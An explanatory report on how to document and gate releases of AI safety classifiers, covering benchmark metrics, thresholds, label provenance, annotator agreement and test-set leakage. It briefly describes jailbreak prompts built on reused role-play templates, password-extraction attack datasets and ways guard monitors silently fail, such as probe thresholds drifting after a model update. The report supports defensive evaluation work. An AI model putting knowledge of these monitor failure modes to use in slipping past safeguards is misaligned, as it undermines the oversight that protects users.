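# Release Gates and Chain-of-Custody Records for Safety Classifier Benchmarks

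## What safety classifiers do and what a release record must show

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or acceptable. It runs alongside the AI system that people talk to, and the surrounding software uses its label to block the text, send it for review or let it through. Before releasing a classifier, a developer tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of labeled texts, to measure how often its labels match the existing ones.

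A release gate, or ship gate, is a written rule that the classifier must meet before it ships. The ship-gate record is the file of evidence behind the decision to ship. It documents where the test data came from, which items the developer kept out of training, the result the rule required, the result the classifier got, how to reproduce that result, and the classifier's known failures. "Ship-gate record" has no standard definition, and different teams will include different things in it. The practice borrows from dataset documentation, software release engineering, statistics and the handling of evidence in criminal cases.

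### What the classifier reads and returns

Most safety classifiers read text at one of two places. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, calls them input guards and output guards. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model does, so blocking a prompt there avoids running the main model. An output guard reads the answer before the user sees it, because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. Some products run both guards, and others run only one. If the main model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning can be screened too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, scores the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately.

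An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's hidden states as input instead of text. Hidden states are the arrays of numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. A probe adds little computation because the main model has already done most of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They also built a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger language model. In one configuration, the probe passed on 8% of all prompts. A cascade contains two models and two cut-off scores, and a change to any of the four can change what the product blocks.

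Classifiers also vary in their outputs. Some return a score, but guard models built on language models usually return a word, as *TWGuard* (2026) explains. Llama Guard, for instance, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and an evaluator who wants a score has to take it from the probability of that token. Two teams testing the same model can therefore get different decisions if one reads the word and the other applies its own cut-off to the probability.

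OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Older classifiers infer a policy from thousands of labelled examples without seeing its text. Changing the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard in effect creates a new classifier with the same weights, so the policy is part of what is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

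### Counting right and wrong decisions

Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful, on which a classifier makes these decisions:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 200 |
| Acceptable prompts | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 180 of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the other 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. (Some evaluators report the complement, 95%, and call it specificity.) Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 180 of 220, or 82%. F1 folds precision and recall into one number through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

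F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 86% for the table above.

These formulas don't specify what counts as one item. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, applies them to an agent's whole run and counts a harmless run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any point. If its errors were independent, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate on single steps would have a false-positive rate of about 18% on twenty-step runs.

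The mix of harmful and acceptable items also affects some of the measures. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one class of item, so adding more acceptable prompts of the same kind doesn't change either of them, but it does change precision and F1. If the same classifier is run on 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 90 of the harmful prompts and flags 4,995 acceptable ones, so its precision drops from 82% to under 2%.

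A high share of harmful items in a benchmark inflates F1. A rule that flags everything has perfect recall, and its F1 is 2p/(1+p), where p is the share of harmful items. This rule scores 13% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which roughly 7% are toxic, and 62% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's account of how it tests its own detector, reports that the same rule scores 84.44% on its pool of 16 public benchmarks. An F1 of 85% would therefore be a strong result on ToxicChat, but on the *Gate AI* pool it would be barely better than flagging everything.

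If a classifier returns a score, the developer has to choose a threshold at or above which items are flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. The operating point is the classifier's recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, which are 90% and 5% in the table. The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat product can tolerate a few misses, whereas a child-safety tool should accept extra false alarms.

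AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random acceptable one. It does not depend on the threshold, as Google notes in its developer material. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three acceptable ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one acceptable prompt, so AUROC is 0.89. Adding 0.1 to every score changes neither the ranking nor AUROC. But with a threshold of 0.65, the classifier then flags one of the three acceptable prompts, where before it flagged none.

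Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set activation probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze them, and then replaced the underlying language model with an updated public release. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons but in only two of the second nine. In one other, it fell by at least half, which made the guardrail laxer than intended. Probes are especially vulnerable because a new language model directly changes their input, but any classifier with a fixed threshold can fail this way if its scores shift, and a reader who sees only AUROC would not find out.

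### What a score leaves out

Artificial Analysis says there is "no common standard" for evaluating guard models. A reader who wants to judge a release from a published score therefore has to know which data, classifier version, threshold and rule produced it.

The data matter most when the headline figure is an average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has a test error of 2.64%, a weighted average over nine datasets in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but it misses 26.25% of attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model disguised as stories. A simpler probe in the same comparison missed 87.88% of attacks buried in very long prompts, yet its overall error was only 3.53%. The weighting is defensible for a company whose traffic is almost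 all harmless, but a deployer with different traffic needs the separate results for all nine datasets.

The names of the model and the benchmark do not fully specify a test either. OpenAI ran gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat with a short prompt adapted from its internal policies, while Artificial Analysis ran it on the same benchmark with a broad policy of its own, so the two tests covered different configurations. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a compact guard model, discloses a subtler mismatch between testing and deployment. Its evaluation gives the model each response alone, as though a user had typed it, and the paper acknowledges that the model would not receive responses this way in deployment. It also reports F1 under three aggregations. On one test set, F1 for the harmful class alone is 0.852, and the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes is 0.866. With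 a release threshold of 0.86, the model would fail on the first measure and pass on the second.

Goehausen and Sousa complain that published evaluations often tune a separate threshold for each dataset or do not disclose the operating point. Their remedy is a single threshold for every dataset, chosen to give the highest F1 with at most 1% false positives. Their own results also show that similar F1 scores can come from very different thresholds. Across five rounds of training on different portions of the data, the selected thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%. They call this tight clustering, but the thresholds seem widely spread.

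A developer who sees the results before setting the release rule can pick a rule that the classifier passes. The classifier in the worked example passes a gate that requires an F1 of at least 85% but fails one that requires a false-positive rate of at most 1%. A good rule also sets a confidence bound, because a recall of 90% measured on 200 items could easily be off by a few points. Repeated use of a test set does similar harm but is harder to notice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports three of its four internal test sets as development sets because they influenced decisions to accept or reject changes during development, though many developers would have kept calling them held-out.

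### Chain of custody, in court and in a benchmark

Criminal courts have long had to connect a result to the material it came from. One bag of white powder looks like another, so a log of everyone who held the bag ties the one in the courtroom to the one from the scene. If the log has a gap, the defence can argue that somebody swapped or contaminated the contents. The *chain of custody* entry in the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. The *Chain Of Custody* entry in NIST's separate forensic science lexicon also covers an item's storage, up to its final return or disposal.

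Digital files are easy to alter without a visible trace. Unlike powder, however, a file can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes completely if a single bit changes. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, advise evidence handlers to hash a file as close to its collection as possible and to store the hash where people with access to the evidence cannot alter it. If the hashes match, a copy is as good as the original. They also list ways the chain of custody can break. Someone may change the evidence before it is hashed, or change it afterwards and replace the stored hash. With the older algorithms MD5 and SHA-1, someone can construct two versions of a file that share a hash. Files and hashes can also change by accident.

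Much of this applies to benchmarks with little adjustment. The test set, the classifier's weights, the policy text and the table of outputs are all files, so a developer can hash each one and log who ran which step and when. Benchmarks are also open to the same failures. If a developer deletes awkward items from a test set before hashing it, the hash won't reveal the deletion. A hash stored on the developer's own server, where the same staff can replace it, gives outsiders little evidence that the files are unchanged.

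An evidence room protects an item by keeping people away from it, but this can't be done with a public benchmark, which exists in any number of copies. Training can also include the test items without changing the file, so a hash cannot detect this kind of leakage, the passage of information from test items into training or tuning, which inflates the result. Nor does a custody record show that the labels are right, only that they are the ones the developer started with. Independence is also harder to achieve, because an evidence room clerk gains nothing from a conviction, while the developer of a classifier often collects the data, runs the test, keeps the log and wants the release. Benchmarks are easier to retest, since anyone with the files can run one again, whereas a laboratory may use up a sample in testing it. Repetition gives outsiders a powerful check, but it also lets a developer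 run the test ten times and publish the best run.

### The parts of a ship-gate record

The term "ship-gate" is used in alphaonedev's *ai-memory ship-gate*, a governance document for memory software for AI agents. The software is unrelated to safety classifiers, but the rules are a fair model for them. A failure in any test phase blocks the release. Every result file carries the software's version, the exact code commit and an identifier for the run, and a pass for version 0.6.3 does not extend to 0.6.3.1 until someone runs the tests again. The document acknowledges that a test script that always reported a pass would go unnoticed until it missed a real defect. A deliberately failing test would expose such a script, but it is still only planned. *Manifest schema* is closer to the subject of this report. It describes the run manifest of one detector project, a machine-written file with the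 code commit, software versions, random seeds, data hashes and a leakage report for each evaluation.

The documentation half of the practice goes back to two proposals from the late 2010s. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which describe a dataset's purpose, how it was collected, and its suitable uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that report a model's intended uses and its measured performance under different conditions. Neither format requires hashes that tie a test run to a specific set of weights.

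A release record has three kinds of readers. The releaser decides whether the classifier ships. The deployer, often at another company, puts it into a product. The outside reviewer may be an auditor, a regulator or a customer's security team, and has no reason to accept the developer's claims without evidence.

| Part of the record | Question it answers | Who needs the answer, and why |
|---|---|---|
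| Data provenance | Where did each test item and its label come from, and who handled them? | The outside reviewer, to judge the labels; the deployer, to compare the items with real traffic |
| Split manifest | Which items went into training, which into calibration (setting the threshold) and which into the test? | The outside reviewer, to look for leakage |
| Pass rule | What result did the developer require, and when did they write the requirement down? | The releaser, to decide; the outside reviewer, to confirm that the rule came before the result |
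| Results | What are recall and the false-positive rate at the shipped threshold, dataset by dataset? | The releaser, to apply the rule; the deployer, to estimate misses and false alarms |
| Reproduction recipe, with the run manifest | Which code, data, model and settings give the same numbers again? | The outside reviewer, to repeat the test |
| Hashes of the classifier's files, with an attestation (a signed statement that a named party ran a named step on files with given hashes) | Is the classifier in use the one that the developer tested? | The deployer, before switching it on and after every update |
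| Named limitations | Where does the classifier fail, how often, and with what consequence? | The releaser, to accept or refuse the risk; the deployer, to add other safeguards |

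## Recording where the benchmark's items and labels came from

A provenance entry records the origin and handling of one test item and its label. The developer can keep these entries in a table with one row per item. A single description of the whole benchmark is quicker to write, but it can hide large differences between the parts. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 21 multilingual safety resources one language at a time. It warns that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may hold only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by a single annotator.

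### The fields of an entry

This is a completed entry for an invented prompt, "How do I open my front door lock without the key?", from an invented dataset called HomeChat:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source dataset and pinned revision | HomeChat, commit 7c2e91d |
| Original identifier | Row 2187 |
| Collection date | User wrote it in March 2025; developer downloaded it on 4 May 2026 |
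| Licence | CC BY 4.0 |
| Author of the text | A person (for generated text, the model and its version) |
| Transformations | Machine translation from German, with corrections by a German speaker |
| Original label | "Unsafe: burglary" |
| Mapped label | Acceptable, under rule 4 of the developer's policy, version 3 |
| Evidence for the label | Two annotators disagreed; a third decided, citing rule 4 |

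A pinned revision is the exact version of the source that the developer downloaded. Recording only the dataset's name isn't enough, because public datasets change and do not always match their documentation. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) merged 13 public sources into a benchmark of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. One source's documentation listed 350 rows, but its repository contained 347. Another source's paper described more than 3,000 skills, but the repository contained three. The team recorded both the claimed and actual counts and did not try to recreate the missing items.

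The source also affects how well a classifier appears to work. Wang and colleagues trained one detector that wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when they split the data at random. It wrongly flagged 62.4% of benign skills from sources that were not in its training data.

The original identifier lets a reviewer find the item in the source and compare the two texts. Knowing when a prompt was written helps a reviewer judge whether it predates a new kind of attack, or is old enough to have entered a model's training data. The licence determines whether the developer may republish the item. Among the 13 sources, some had permissive licences, one allowed only academic research, and one had no stated terms.

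The next field records whether a person or a model wrote the text. Dataset descriptions are not always reliable on this point: Onuoha and colleagues traced some supposedly native-authored material to English text and machine translation. If nobody knows who wrote an item, the developer should write "unknown". Of the 8,414 malicious records that Wang and colleagues collected, 3,944 came from a source that mixes real-world and generated skills without marking which is which. They entered these as "mixed/unresolved" rather than guess from the file names.

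Transformations include translation, trimming, redaction and rewording, all of which change what the classifier reads. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that used the same translation and checking steps for Hausa and Swahili material. The Swahili text comfortably passed the project's quality threshold, but the Hausa policy material fell below it. The researchers also found the same raw text in several supposedly separate datasets, because successive teams had relabelled it. A developer who merges those datasets may count one prompt several times, which also makes it harder to separate training data from test data.

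### One prompt under two policies

The last three fields record the label's own history, because a label depends on a policy as well as on the text. Suppose HomeChat's policy forbids all instructions for defeating a lock, while the developer's policy forbids them only if the user seems to be planning to enter someone else's property. Flagging the front-door prompt is then a true positive under HomeChat's policy but a false positive under the developer's. If the developer copied the "unsafe" label into the new benchmark, the benchmark would penalise a classifier for correctly following the developer's policy.

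*LPG* (2026), a paper on guard models that read a written policy, tested this dependence by deleting only the rule that each harmful item broke, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%, which suggests that it relied less on the policy it was given than on what harmful text usually looks like.

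The choice of policy can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. This label counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The largest model's F1 is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on the Aegis prompt benchmark, but 68.8% and 81.3% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The report gives an average of 90.0% over seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 86%, below the 87.0% that the report gives for a competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. A deployer with one policy has to choose one mode, so 86% is the more realistic figure.

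Whoever merges datasets must convert each source's labels to a common policy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, publishes its conversion tables. One table maps the source category "Microaggression" to "Others (non-harm)". A deployer who wants to block microaggressions can see from this table that the benchmark would count those blocks as false positives.

Other projects relabel some or all of the items. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine datasets and argues that mapping their labels directly "introduces mismatch and noise". Three models relabelled every item, the team accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed, and human annotators reviewed the disputed conversations. *Omni-UBench* (2026) maps labels directly where the categories are compatible and uses a language model to help relabel the rest. Relabelling can fit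 the new policy better, but it replaces the source's evidence with new evidence, often a model's output. The developer should keep the original label either way, so that a reader who disagrees with the mapping can redo it.

### Evidence, agreement and adjudication

Wang and colleagues record the evidence for a label in two fields. One gives the kind of evidence, such as human review, a test run or an automated scan, and the other gives how far they rely on it. Of the 182,699 records they collected, 169,676 rested on automated scans, all of which they kept out of the main benchmark. They therefore changed the label "malicious" to "uncertain" when it came from ClawHub Security Signals, whose labels are scanner verdicts, but kept it when it came from SkillLeakBench, where human review and run-time checks supported it.

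For labels assigned by people, the evidence includes how often the annotators agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading if most items are acceptable, because two annotators who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 prompts as harmful and agree on 910 of the 1,000. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Despite 91% agreement, each annotator accepts 45 of the 100 prompts that the other marks as harmful.

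A low kappa can have causes other than careless work. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for a dataset of prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, which were likely to divide people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines disagreements between language models acting as annotators and finds several causes. Some models judged the prompt when the task was to judge the response. Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy, such as how to treat a refusal that also explains where to look for the answer, or from differences in values, as with informational answers about sex. Clearer instructions can fix the misreadings, and a more detailed policy can close the gaps. Differences in values will remain, so the developer has to decide whose view the benchmark adopts and record that choice.

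Adjudication is the procedure for settling disputed labels. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes an unusually careful one. Two of five annotators label each item without seeing each other's answers or getting help from a language model. A language model also assesses the item. If there is a dispute, a sixth person, the lead adjudicator, and a second language model each propose a resolution. The three annotators who have not yet labelled the item then vote on the proposals without knowing who wrote them, so they can't simply defer to the lead adjudicator or reject a proposal because a model wrote it.

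Outsiders can check adjudications more easily if the developer publishes every decision. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, did this for a benchmark of three scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. They ran each scanner on 170 files and kept a ledger with a reviewed entry for each of the 510 results. The review mattered because a scanner does not always give a verdict and may, for example, comment on a file's licence or stop before it reaches a conclusion. The researchers froze the ledger and the list of files, recorded a hash of each, and used a script to compute the benchmark results from them. The raw outputs are also public, so a reader who doubts an entry can look up the output behind it.

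Lan and colleagues based the benchmark's true labels on how they built each file, so no scanner's verdict influenced the labels. The labels still depend on the team's decision to label a file by whether it is malicious. By that standard, the scanner ModelAudit wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 families of benign files, because it warned about code structures that can run commands when someone loads the file. Those warnings could count as correct under a policy that forbids such structures altogether. Readers can trace each labeling decision, but the paper doesn't report how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed.

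### Labels from a related model

Language models now do much of the labelling. This can inflate a safety classifier's score if the model that labelled the test data is related to the classifier, for example because it also labelled the classifier's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in which a language model's score is inflated because the model that generated its training data is related to the model that judges its answers.

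Suppose the labelling model gets 50 of 1,000 test labels wrong. A classifier that learned from the same model repeats 40 of those mistakes and makes 30 more on other items. The benchmark counts the 40 shared mistakes as correct answers and counts the other 10 mislabelled items, which the classifier got right, as errors. The classifier's measured accuracy is 96%, but its real accuracy is 93%. An unrelated classifier that made the same 30 mistakes and none of the labelling model's would have a measured accuracy of 92% and a real accuracy of 97%.

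Qwen3Guard's developers used larger Qwen models to produce preliminary training labels, which they combined by vote. They report that the combined labels had an F1 above 90% against human labels. This method is reasonable for training data, but a benchmark labeled by Qwen models would be a poor test of Qwen3Guard.

The effect will vary in size and may sometimes not appear. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which evaluates chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors, compared harm labels from GPT-4o-mini with labels from an unrelated Gemini model. The two sets of labels matched on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's, which gave no sign of bias towards OpenAI's models. However, agreement was near chance for five of the eight chatbots, so the labels may be too unreliable for a small bias to show. A provenance entry should include the labelling model's name and version, and state whether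 the classifier belongs to the same model family or was trained on the labelling model's output.

### Records for content the developer cannot republish

A complete provenance table may point to text that the developer has no right to publish or can't publish safely. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the identifying information from the items themselves. For all 9,740 skills (7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign), they publish identifiers, source revisions, original and mapped labels, hashes and split assignments. Readers can use these to establish exactly which items belong to the benchmark and why the team excluded others.

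They also publish the exact instruction text of 9,735 skills. The other five contain sensitive credentials, so they removed these from the public version and note that the five texts differ from those used in the experiments. The full packages follow the terms of each source. Where the team cannot republish a package, it provides the source revision, instructions or code for obtaining it, and a checksum so the reader can confirm they have the same file.

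This arrangement works only while the original source remains available. Two public sources had never released their malicious skills, and the team obtained 236 of them from the original researchers' archives. It now publishes the text of the 186 that remain in the final benchmark, so that part depends less on private copies. AgentTrap, one of the sources, states no redistribution terms, and the team withholds its packages but publishes their instruction text. A developer who copies this approach should check that the law treats packages and instruction text differently.

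### What the label rewards

A benchmark can have accurate labels and still reward a classifier for the wrong reason. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks for models that read images and text. In MSSBench's chat test, each request is paired with a safe scene and a dangerous one. For example, a user might ask for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either while looking down on a rail yard or while standing on the track.

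The audit records seven measurements on a card for each benchmark. Two measure how well a reader can predict the label without the scene, from the image file's properties or from the request alone. The other five cover any file property that reveals the label, the effect of the particular situation on the scores, the gap between ranking scenes and labelling them, the effect of changing the share of unsafe scenes, and the size of any subset that controls for these cues.

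On MSSBench chat, a rule that calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right in 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The rule works because the safe images came from COCO, a standard photograph collection, and the unsafe ones came from the web. A table of source against label would have exposed this. Barrios and Barrios found a different problem in HoliSafe. One model's scores from the request alone reached an AUROC of 0.914, and removing the image improved the ranking for seven of fourteen models. Developers of text benchmarks can make the same checks. If all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the acceptable ones from another, a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset.

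They also found that models often rank two scenes correctly by risk but mislabel at least one of them. Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous scene a higher risk score in 88.0% of the MSSBench chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Part of this gap comes from a badly placed threshold, which a developer can adjust without retraining the model.

Barrios and Barrios wrote down their predictions before each analysis and list 30 that failed. They expected Claude Opus 5.5 to beat the image-size rule by at most two points, but it did so by 6.1. They expected the request alone to outrank the full input on HoliSafe for at least ten models, but it did so for seven. They also built a corrected set of 88 pairs, on which the image-size rule drops to 50%, and predicted that a classifier using only file metadata would fall to chance there too. It reached an AUROC of 0.597, so a weak cue remains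 that anyone using the corrected set needs to know about.

In the audit, two annotators checked 100 model answers for safety warnings without seeing the image, the model's name or each other's labels. They agreed on 98.9% of the 93 answers that both could label. Barrios and Barrios disclose that they rejected two earlier annotation files, one of which exactly repeated another file's labels. Without a history of the labels, such a copy could be mistaken for perfect agreement between annotators.

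### A fully traced label can still be wrong

Wang and colleagues found four records in AgentTrap with identical skill text, two labelled benign and two malicious. All four had strong evidence from test runs. Each label may have been right in its original test, since the surrounding environment differed, but the labels contradicted each other when applied to the text alone. They excluded this group and every other skill with conflicting labels, 34 in all.

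Finding wrong labels requires someone to recheck the items. Barrios and Barrios report that one annotator checked only 20 MSSBench labels, so their audit gives little evidence of how many are wrong. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators reversed the original harmful-or-safe label on 27.5% of the prompts they reviewed from WildGuardMix, a widely used guard-model dataset. Those prompts were the borderline cases mentioned above, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, with three human auditors agreeing unanimously on each change. The auditors reviewed items labelled safe that the paper's system had flagged as harmful, so they could correct labels only in the system's favour and would have missed any error the system shared.

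A random sample avoids this bias. A developer might have people relabel 200 randomly chosen items without showing them the existing labels or the classifier's output. If 10 of the existing labels turn out to be wrong, the benchmark's label error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. This estimate belongs in the record because label errors limit what the release gate can test. If 5% of the items labelled acceptable are actually harmful, a classifier that made no mistakes would still have a measured false-positive rate of 5% and would fail a gate set at 1%.

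## Recording the split and checking it for leakage

A provenance entry documents an item and its label, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the classifier learned from that item before the test. The split manifest assigns every item to training, calibration or test. These four invented rows begin with the front-door prompt from HomeChat:

| Item | Content hash | Source | Group | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
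| HC-2187 | 9f3a…c41e | HomeChat | G-412 | Test |
| HC-2203 | 5be0…7d26 | HomeChat | G-412 | Test |
| DT-0031 | e81c…09ab | DoorTalk | G-977 | Training |
| DT-0108 | 27d4…b6f3 | DoorTalk | G-1350 | Calibration |

The item identifier links to the provenance entry. The content hash lets a reviewer confirm that nobody has edited the item since the split and find exact copies, which have the same hash. The source column lets an evaluator hold out a whole dataset. The group identifier marks items that must stay together. For example, HC-2203 is the front-door question with one word changed, so the two prompts share a group and a role. A reviewer can check with a few lines of code that no group has two roles.

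Developers use training items to fit the classifier's weights. They use calibration items, which many papers call validation data, to choose its threshold and sometimes to decide when to stop training. They should use test items only to produce the reported result. A threshold chosen to give a 1% false-positive rate on one set of items may give a higher rate on new ones.

The vendor's evaluation of Gate AI doesn't make clear whether the headline threshold was chosen on test data. Goehausen and Sousa use five-fold cross-validation: they divide 12,111 items into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every part. One passage of their paper says they chose the threshold on the pooled test predictions, while another says they used separate validation data. If the first is right, the reported false-positive rate of 1.0% only restates the limit they set.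 The effect is probably small, because a single threshold can't overfit 12,111 items by much, but a manifest giving each item's role in each of the five rounds would show which passage is correct.

### How test items reach the training data

Exact copies are the easiest kind of leakage to find. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, merged 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and found that 10.5% of the items were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Holding out one dataset at a time does not seem to eliminate this leakage, although Fomin writes that it does. If the held-out dataset shares a prompt with another dataset, the other copy is still in the training data.

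Comparing hashes won't find a paraphrase, because its hash differs from the original's. Shared templates can also cause leakage. People who write jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, often reuse a long role-play text and change only the request at the end. A classifier trained on some versions can recognise the template in the rest. Cutting long prompts into chunks and then splitting the chunks at random causes a similar problem, because pieces of the same prompt end up in both training and test.

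Whole datasets can also be related. Fomin merged two datasets from the company Lakera, Mosscap and a small Gandalf dataset, because both consist of attempts to extract a secret password and use the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Behring's *Prompt-Injection Classification* (2026) treats Mosscap and another Gandalf dataset as separate sources, so holding out one may still leave very similar attacks from the other in the training data.

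A developer who builds on someone else's model also inherits its training data. Goehausen and Sousa think several public prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of modern language models. If they do, no split can undo it, because the model was trained on the items before the developer split them.

### Finding near-duplicates

The usual search for near-duplicates starts by breaking each text into short overlapping pieces, called shingles. Goehausen and Sousa use five-character shingles. The phrase "pick a lock" gives seven: "pick ", "ick a", "ck a ", "k a l", " a lo", "a loc" and " lock".

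The next step is to compare the sets of pieces from two texts. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Adding a question mark to "pick a lock" adds one piece, "lock?", so the similarity is 7/8, or 0.88. The phrase "pick the lock" has nine pieces and shares only "pick " and " lock" with the original, so the similarity is 2/14, or 0.14. With a cut-off of about 0.8, which Goehausen and Sousa use, the first pair counts as near-duplicates and the second does not, although its two phrases mean almost the same thing.

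The method can still match longer texts after more editing. Replacing one five-letter word in a 300-character prompt changes at most 9 of its 296 pieces, which leaves a similarity of 287/305, or 0.94. The method also matches prompts that share a long template and differ only in a short request. If the template is short and the request is long, most of the pieces differ, and the developer has to rely on a template identifier from the provenance table.

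Comparing every pair takes too long for a large collection. Fomin's 105,000 prompts would need about 5.5 billion comparisons. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each set of pieces with a short list of numbers. To get each number, the developer applies a hash function to every piece in a text and keeps only the smallest value. Every piece found in either of two texts is equally likely to have the smallest value overall, and the texts' smallest values match only if the piece with that value occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching values estimates the similarity to within a few hundredths.

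A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing most of the lists at all. The developer might cut each list of 128 values into 16 bands of eight and compare two texts only if they agree on every value in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

which is about 95% at a similarity of 0.8, 6% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.3. A few real near-duplicates will slip through, so the record should include these settings.

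The developer then joins the matching pairs into groups and gives each group one identifier. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C are less alike. Goehausen and Sousa also merge groups that share a parent prompt. Every member of a group goes to the same side of the split.

Shingles miss paraphrases, translations and encoded text, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge. Behring instead uses sentence embeddings. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can catch some paraphrases, but they need a cut-off too. *Project specification (filled at end of Phase 0)* (2026), a document from Behring's project, reports a trial on 50 labelled pairs. At the chosen cut-off of 0.80, the method wrongly matched none of the different pairs but missed a third of the duplicates. GPT-4o had supplied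 the labels, and no person had yet checked them.

Another document from Behring's project, *Post-split cross-source leakage cleanup*, describes deleting any training or validation item that is identical to a test item or has a similarity of at least 0.85 to one. This removed 180 training rows and left the test set intact, which is sensible because changing the test set would make results harder to compare. *Data decisions* then reports no overlaps at 0.85, which is expected because the cleanup had just removed them. The 180 deleted rows are more informative, so a record should give the number of overlaps before cleaning as well as after.

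### Choosing what to hold out

The way a developer splits the data determines what the test result means.

| Split | What stays together | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | How well does the classifier handle more items like its training data, including near-copies? |
| Grouped | Near-duplicates and items from the same parent prompt or template | How well does it handle new items from familiar sources? |
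| Leave-one-dataset-out | Everything from one source | How well does it handle a source it has never seen? |
| Leave-one-category-out | Every source of one kind of attack | How well does it handle an unfamiliar kind of attack? |

A random split can be appropriate when a company trains on a random sample of its own traffic and expects next month's traffic to look the same. The test score then approximates performance on that traffic, provided near-copies of training examples are as common there as in the test set. Most public benchmarks, however, are collections of other people's datasets, and a deployer's traffic will not come from any of them.

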